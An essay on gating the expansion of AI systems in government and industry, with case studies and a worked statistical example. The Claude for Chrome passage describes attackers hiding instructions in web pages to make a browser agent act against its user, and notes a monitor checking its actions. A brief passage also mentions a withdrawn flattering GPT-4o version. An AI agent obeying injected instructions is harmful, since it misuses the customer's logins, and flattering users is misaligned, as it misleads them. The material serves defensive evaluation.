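The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases of about two weeks each, with a decision after each one. Only officials used the chatbot in the first three phases, and some of them tried to break it. A dozen outside users tried it in the fourth, and the team invited 1,000 people for the fifth. Nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful. But experts who checked a sample found the answers less accurate than a government website requires, and a few contained made-up information. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they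 trusted GOV.UK. The team therefore went back to work on accuracy before giving more people access.

| Stage | People | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Private trial, results published January 2024 | 1,000 invited | Not published |
| Web pilot, from 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| App pilot, four weeks | 641 | 2,670 |
| Unpublicised release in the app, from 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 |
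| Official launch, 14 May 2026 | Open to 563,000 registered app users | |

The app pilot was much smaller than the web pilot before it, which was sensible because the team had changed the product and moved it to phones. By launch, the team had also replaced OpenAI's model with Anthropic's Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

The unpublicised release was a simple way to observe ordinary users before large numbers arrived. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot performed as well as it had in the pilot, and that outside security experts tested it before release. People have to opt in, and anyone who doesn't can still use the ordinary website. In August the team still called the chatbot experimental in Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). Putting it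 on the full website would be a far bigger step, since the site has more than 11 million users a week, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*.

An organization can also expand in stages based on risk instead of the number of users. Pennsylvania started with the lowest-risk uses when it gave staff in 14 agencies a version of ChatGPT for a year. By April 2026, 3,000 employees were using generative AI and another 6,500 were in training, according to *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout* (Nihill, 2026).

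OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the progress of the company's most advanced models into research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that a safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards before each move. The move to staff use adds few people, but OpenAI treats it as a large change in risk because the model can now reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. In the imaginary benefits agency, the equivalent would be connecting the assistant to the payment system, which would deserve a gate even if only one office used it.

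### Conditions that a system can fail

A gate between stages needs a measure, a pass mark and a number of cases to test, all written down before the results arrive. GOV.UK Chat had good measures. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the team reviewed 1,338 answers from the app pilot. If the 90% comes from those answers, the true figure is probably between 88% and 92%. The 64% satisfaction score is much weaker evidence because it appears to come from 45 survey responses. The share of all users who were satisfied could easily be as low as 50% or as high as 78%.

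However, the team's reports don't give a minimum accuracy score for launch. The team counted an answer as inaccurate if it left out part of what the user had asked, and one answer in ten failed this demanding standard. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends partly on how often people make mistakes when they search the website themselves, and in 2024 the team said it had not compared the two.

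Anthropic's Claude for Chrome shows a different problem, that a pass mark can become too easy. It is an AI agent that reads web pages and acts on them using the customer's logins. An attacker can hide instructions in a page to make the agent do something the customer never asked for. When the pilot began in August 2025, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Customers could control which sites the agent visited, and it asked before taking risky actions such as purchases. The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate and doubted that it could be wise to release such a product without complete protection.

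Anthropic kept the product in a pilot for about a year. At an intermediate release in November 2025, Anthropic compared the new version with the original safeguards. In August 2026 it opened the product to all paying customers, with the results in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*:

| Test | Model | Safeguards around the model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Pilot version | None | 23.6% |
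| Pilot, August 2025 | Pilot version | Those at launch | 11.2% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Strongest available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Latest | 0% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Latest | 0.3% |

The 2026 percentages count only attacks that reached the model, and they come from a different test, so they aren't directly comparable with the pilot's figures. Anthropic had retired a test dating from the pilot because none of its attacks succeeded against Opus 5, even without extra safeguards. On the harder test, 3.8% did. A gate that still used the old test would have given the unprotected model a perfect score. The written conditions should therefore let the evaluator replace a test that everything passes, but forbid the project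 team from replacing one that the system fails.

The general release also reduced human checking by letting the agent act without asking for approval each time, while a separate program compares each action with the customer's request. Anthropic ran the harder test with that program switched on, so the results describe the product customers get. But it published percentages without the number of attacks, which limits what a reader can conclude from 0%. If none of 300 attacks succeeded, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Anthropic says all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

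### Someone who can say no

A gate also needs a named person who has the authority to refuse and will not lose a bonus or budget for doing so. Companies that build advanced AI commonly promise to halt under certain conditions and to have some form of oversight, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Those promises are worth more when outsiders know who would order a halt.

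In April 2025, OpenAI's leaders had the power to refuse a release. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The people who can refuse a release are therefore also responsible for revenue. They may still refuse, but the arrangement would be stronger if a release also needed the advisory group's agreement. The evidence for each review is also still developing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

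Amsterdam refused to expand its pilot of Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. The city had spent five years and hundreds of thousands of euros on the model. It hired consultants, audited the model for bias and corrected the bias it found, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register limited the pilot to April through July 2023. An employee checked each of the model's labels, and the city promised to decide at the end whether the new method was better for Amsterdam's citizens.

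On real applications, the model was still biased and no more effective than the caseworkers. The city shelved the project in autumn 2024, though growing political pressure may also have contributed. The pilot had an end date and a question that could be answered "no", and caseworkers were still there to do the work.

The model's opponents could fairly say that the refusal came years late. A council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the project. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, by Braun, Geiger and Guo, reports that in February 2023, two months before the pilot, Hans de Zwart was astonished to hear of a plan to assess every application. De Zwart, a digital rights campaigner, had informally advised the city for almost two years. A city should decide at the first gate whether to score welfare applicants at all, because a more accurate model would not settle that question.

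### Money, contracts and the way back

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has bought AI scribes, which draft notes of medical appointments, in a way that lets it stop. The pilot began at 10 medical centers in October 2025, according to ExecutiveBiz, and compared products from Abridge and Knowtex, according to ABC15. Abridge's pilot contract was reportedly worth $5.3 million. Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech* gives the history.

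The contract for wider use is capped at $775.72 million over five years, shared among several suppliers (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*). Individual medical centers and regional networks place their own orders, and the cap is not a commitment to spend, so a center can order from another supplier if one supplier's notes get worse.

The medical evidence is harder to judge. Before the pilot, officials told Congress that their criteria included user acceptance and veterans' perceptions, according to GovCIO Media's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*. By December, two months into the pilot, the department already planned to reach every medical center during 2026, as *VA Doctors Can Finally Look You in the Eye* (2025) reported. In September 2026 it still described the expansion as gradual, according to *VA to gradually expand medical AI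 scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026). By then Abridge was operating in more than 75 of the department's 170 medical centers.

Clinicians must approve every note, and a national team audits a sample. *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, says Abridge was on course to record its 400,000th visit by late June. It also quotes an Abridge employee saying the company always ranked first for quality. A ranking can help a center choose between suppliers, but it doesn't show how many notes contain a wrong dose or leave out a symptom. The department could make each new order conditional on the latest audited error rate.

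The US military moved faster, trying a similar tool for six weeks in late 2025 and then phasing it into hospitals and clinics worldwide during 2026, according to the Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026).

A gate on one product can also miss people who do the same task with another. For example, a clinician who drafts notes with a general chat tool is outside the staged rollout of the scribe. The VA Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that department leaders compared the department's general chat tools to search engines and emphasised each user's responsibility.

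For the benefits agency, the exit rights should be specific enough to use on a bad day. The contract could say that:

- the agency orders each stage separately and owes nothing for stages it does not order
- the supplier gives 60 days' notice before changing the model, and keeps the old one available for six months afterwards
- the agency owns the logs of every draft, warning and software version
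- the agency may stop without proving a breach, and the supplier must help with the return to manual work.

Before each stage starts, the agency should set aside money for evaluation and give control of it to someone outside the project team. The cost is modest. If a reviewer needs 30 minutes per case, checking 300 cases a week takes 150 hours, or the work of four to five full-time reviewers.

Rollback can mean returning to an earlier version of the system, which may take an hour, or working without it, which requires enough staff. Suppose the assistant saves caseworkers ten minutes a case. At 2,000 cases a month, working without it takes about 330 extra hours a month, which three people could cover. At 200,000 cases, it takes more than 33,000 hours, or about 250 extra caseworkers. If the agency has already cut those posts, it can't switch the assistant off without leaving claimants unpaid.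 It should therefore delay the cuts until the large deployment has run well for some time, and have a few offices practise working without the assistant for a week each year.

### The benefits agency at three sizes

Suppose a check of old files shows that caseworkers without the assistant get 1% of awards wrong. The agency wants to expand only if caseworkers using the assistant get fewer wrong. The table counts a decision as wrong if it contains an error that changes the award and reaches the claimant. Experienced reviewers count these errors without seeing the assistant's draft.

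| | 200 cases a month | 2,000 cases a month | 200,000 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | Two, handling new claims | Twenty chosen at random, handling every kind of case | All of them |
| Length | Five months | Three months | Twelve months, then approval expires |
| Cases checked | All 1,000 | A random 1,500 | A random 300 each week |
| Pass | Up to 4 wrong decisions | Up to 8, and up to 3 in 300 for each main group | Up to 2 in the week |
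| Pause | 5 to 15 | 9 to 22, or too many in any group | 3 to 7 in the week |
| Stop | 16 or more | 23 or more | 8 or more in the week, or any decision sent without a caseworker's approval |

A pause keeps the system at its present size while staff look for the cause, and a stop returns the work to caseworkers until somebody re-authorises the assistant.

The pass marks in the first two stages are strict enough that an assistant no better than the old process would pass each one less than 4% of the time. An assistant as good as the one in the Northfield pilot, with two wrong decisions in 1,000, would pass the first stage about 95% of the time. But one that halved the old error rate to 0.5%, a real improvement, would miss the pass mark more than half the time. Five wrong decisions therefore lead to a pause rather than a stop, so that the agency can check more cases under a rule it wrote in advance.

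The second stage must include families, self-employed people and renewals, because the national service will handle all of them. The reviewers should add cases from the smaller groups until they have 300 from each, but leave those extra cases out of the overall count. If three of a group's 300 decisions are wrong, the upper limit on its error rate is about 2.6%. This is looser than the overall standard, and the agency should tighten it for any group that a missed payment would badly hurt.

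This stage is also the time to give caseworkers the workload planned for national use and to plant errors in some drafts. Reviewers catch any planted errors the caseworkers miss before the letters go out.

The last stage is a hundred times larger than the second, so the agency should expand to that size gradually. It could handle 10,000 cases in the first month and 50,000 in the second, drawing the weekly sample from the start. It should stay at each size until it has gone a full month without a pause.

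### What a weekly sample can find

At 200,000 cases a month, the agency decides about 46,000 a week. If 1% are wrong, about 460 people a week get a wrong decision. The chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Weekly sample | At least one error, if 1% are wrong | At least one error, if 0.2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
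| 300 | 95% | 45% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

With a sample of 50 cases, the agency would find no errors in most weeks, even while hundreds of people received wrong decisions. A sample of 300 will usually contain an error, but one error is a poor warning sign because, as the last column shows, nearly half of all weekly samples will contain one even when the assistant is working as well as it did at Northfield.

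The agency pauses when it finds three errors in a week. At an error rate of 0.2%, this causes a false alarm about once every 43 weeks. If the rate jumps to 1%, there is a 58% chance of a pause in the first week and an 82% chance within two weeks. About 920 people will have received wrong decisions by then.

Random samples are poor at finding rare faults. A fault that affects 1 case in 10,000 harms four or five people a week, but a weekly sample of 300 will include one of them only about once every 33 weeks. By then, the fault will have affected about 150 people. Checking 3,000 cases a week would still take more than three weeks on average to find one. Successful appeals and caseworkers' corrections may reveal such a fault sooner.

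Small groups pose a similar problem. One claim in 1,000 involves the unusual pension, so a weekly sample of 300 will include one only about every three weeks. The national service will handle about 46 of these claims a week, so reviewers could draw a separate sample of 20.

### Four ways to control growth

Stage gates with fresh evaluation are the most direct way to control an expansion, because the organisation tests the version it will run with the people it will affect. When this is done well, each evaluation happens before the system reaches the larger group, while the organisation can still easily decide not to expand. Amsterdam's pilot revealed bias that earlier corrections had not removed. The weakness is that a supplier can change the model a week after an evaluation.

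A pre-agreed change plan, of the kind that FDA approves for medical devices, lets routine updates go ahead without a new approval. It can be stricter than an approval gate, because people choose the tests before anyone has an interest in a particular result. The benefits agency might agree that a new model can go live if, on 3,000 past claims, it makes no more serious errors than the old one, both overall and in each main group. A plan would also suit GOV.UK Chat, whose team built it to accept new models as they appear. Because a plan can't cover a change that nobody foresaw, and its tests can go out of date, as Anthropic's did, it should have an end date.

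Under the third approach, the organisation releases the system early, watches it closely and rolls it back quickly if something goes wrong. This brings the benefits sooner and finds faults that no tester would think of. It works best when harm appears within hours and an earlier version is ready, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. The drawbacks are that somebody always suffers the harm that triggers the rollback, and that monitoring takes extra computing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, monitoring adds 20% to the computing OpenAI uses during development.

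Automatic expiry ends a system's approval on a fixed date, or after a fixed number of cases, unless somebody renews it. It is the only one of the four approaches that deals with a system everyone has forgotten. It also puts the burden of argument on the system's sponsor, whereas the other three usually put it on critics. It works best when the person deciding on renewal must see new evidence and the organisation has a funded plan for working without the system. Otherwise renewal becomes routine, as it may have done with France's camera trial, or impossible to refuse because nobody can do the work by hand.

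Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This is close to giving the reports an expiry date, except that a late review doesn't take the model off sale.

### The cost of waiting

There is a serious argument against gates, and the benefits agency's own figures support it. If the assistant reduces wrong decisions from 1% to 0.2%, it prevents 1,600 of them a month at full scale. The first two stages take eight months, so waiting that long would allow about 12,800 wrong decisions that the assistant could have prevented. If the agency instead launches everywhere at once, and busy caseworkers catch only half of the assistant's errors, 2% of decisions will be wrong, which adds 2,000 wrong decisions a month.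 Reversing the launch within a month would keep that harm far below the 12,800 wrong decisions that waiting could allow. On these figures, an immediate launch is the better choice unless the chance of failure is above 86%.

James McLain, who runs the Milwaukee veterans' medical center, said it would probably have lost clinicians if it had delayed AI note-taking by two years, since newly trained ones expect such tools. Some faults also appear only in use. IT Brief UK reported that when one of OpenAI's systems misbehaved in deployment, the company turned the incidents into new tests before restoring access, and that it found such tests more useful when they resembled real conditions.

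Expanding in stages lets an agency find faults that appear in use before the tool handles every case. If a fault will appear among the first 2,000 cases, the agency can find it there without exposing 200,000. Quinn Anex-Ries made a similar point about Pennsylvania's pilot, warning that wrong information may already be circulating widely if an organisation learns about a tool's inaccuracies only once every employee has it.

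The 86% also depends on the agency being able to reverse course within a month, which at full scale means finding about 250 caseworkers. If it takes a year to hire and train them, the failed launch causes 24,000 extra wrong decisions, and an immediate launch is the worse choice once the chance of failure exceeds about 35%. The calculation also treats all errors as equal, but paying one family correctly doesn't make up for another losing its home because of a wrong refusal.

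Finally, much of the delay is avoidable. The first gate requires 1,000 checked cases, and the agency would have them in one month if it started with ten offices instead of two. Checking 1,500 cases in the second stage could also take one month with more reviewers. Shortening the two stages from eight months to two would reduce the number of wrong decisions caused by waiting from 12,800 to 3,200. Some evidence, such as the results of appeals, can't be hurried, but the agency can keep collecting it after the gate if the harm is repairable.

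The right control therefore depends on how bad the harm is, how soon anyone would notice it and whether anyone could undo it.

| Harm | Main control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and quickly visible, such as wrong opening hours | Early release, monitoring and rollback | Waiting probably costs people more than the errors do |
| Serious but repairable, such as a wrongly refused benefit | Fresh evaluation for new groups and purposes, and a change plan for routine updates | The agency can repay the money, but some claimants can't wait for it |
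| Severe or irreversible, such as a lasting injury | Fresh evaluation at every gate, with human approval of each case until the evidence is good enough | Rollback comes too late for the person harmed |
| Slow or hard to notice, such as bias or a gradual widening of surveillance | Automatic expiry, with an independent evaluation before renewal | No single event will set off an alarm |

Most large systems can cause more than one of these harms, so they need more than one control. The benefits agency could run a fresh evaluation when it adds self-employed people, follow a change plan when the supplier updates the model, and check the weekly sample in between. The system's approval would expire after twelve months even if every weekly sample had passed.
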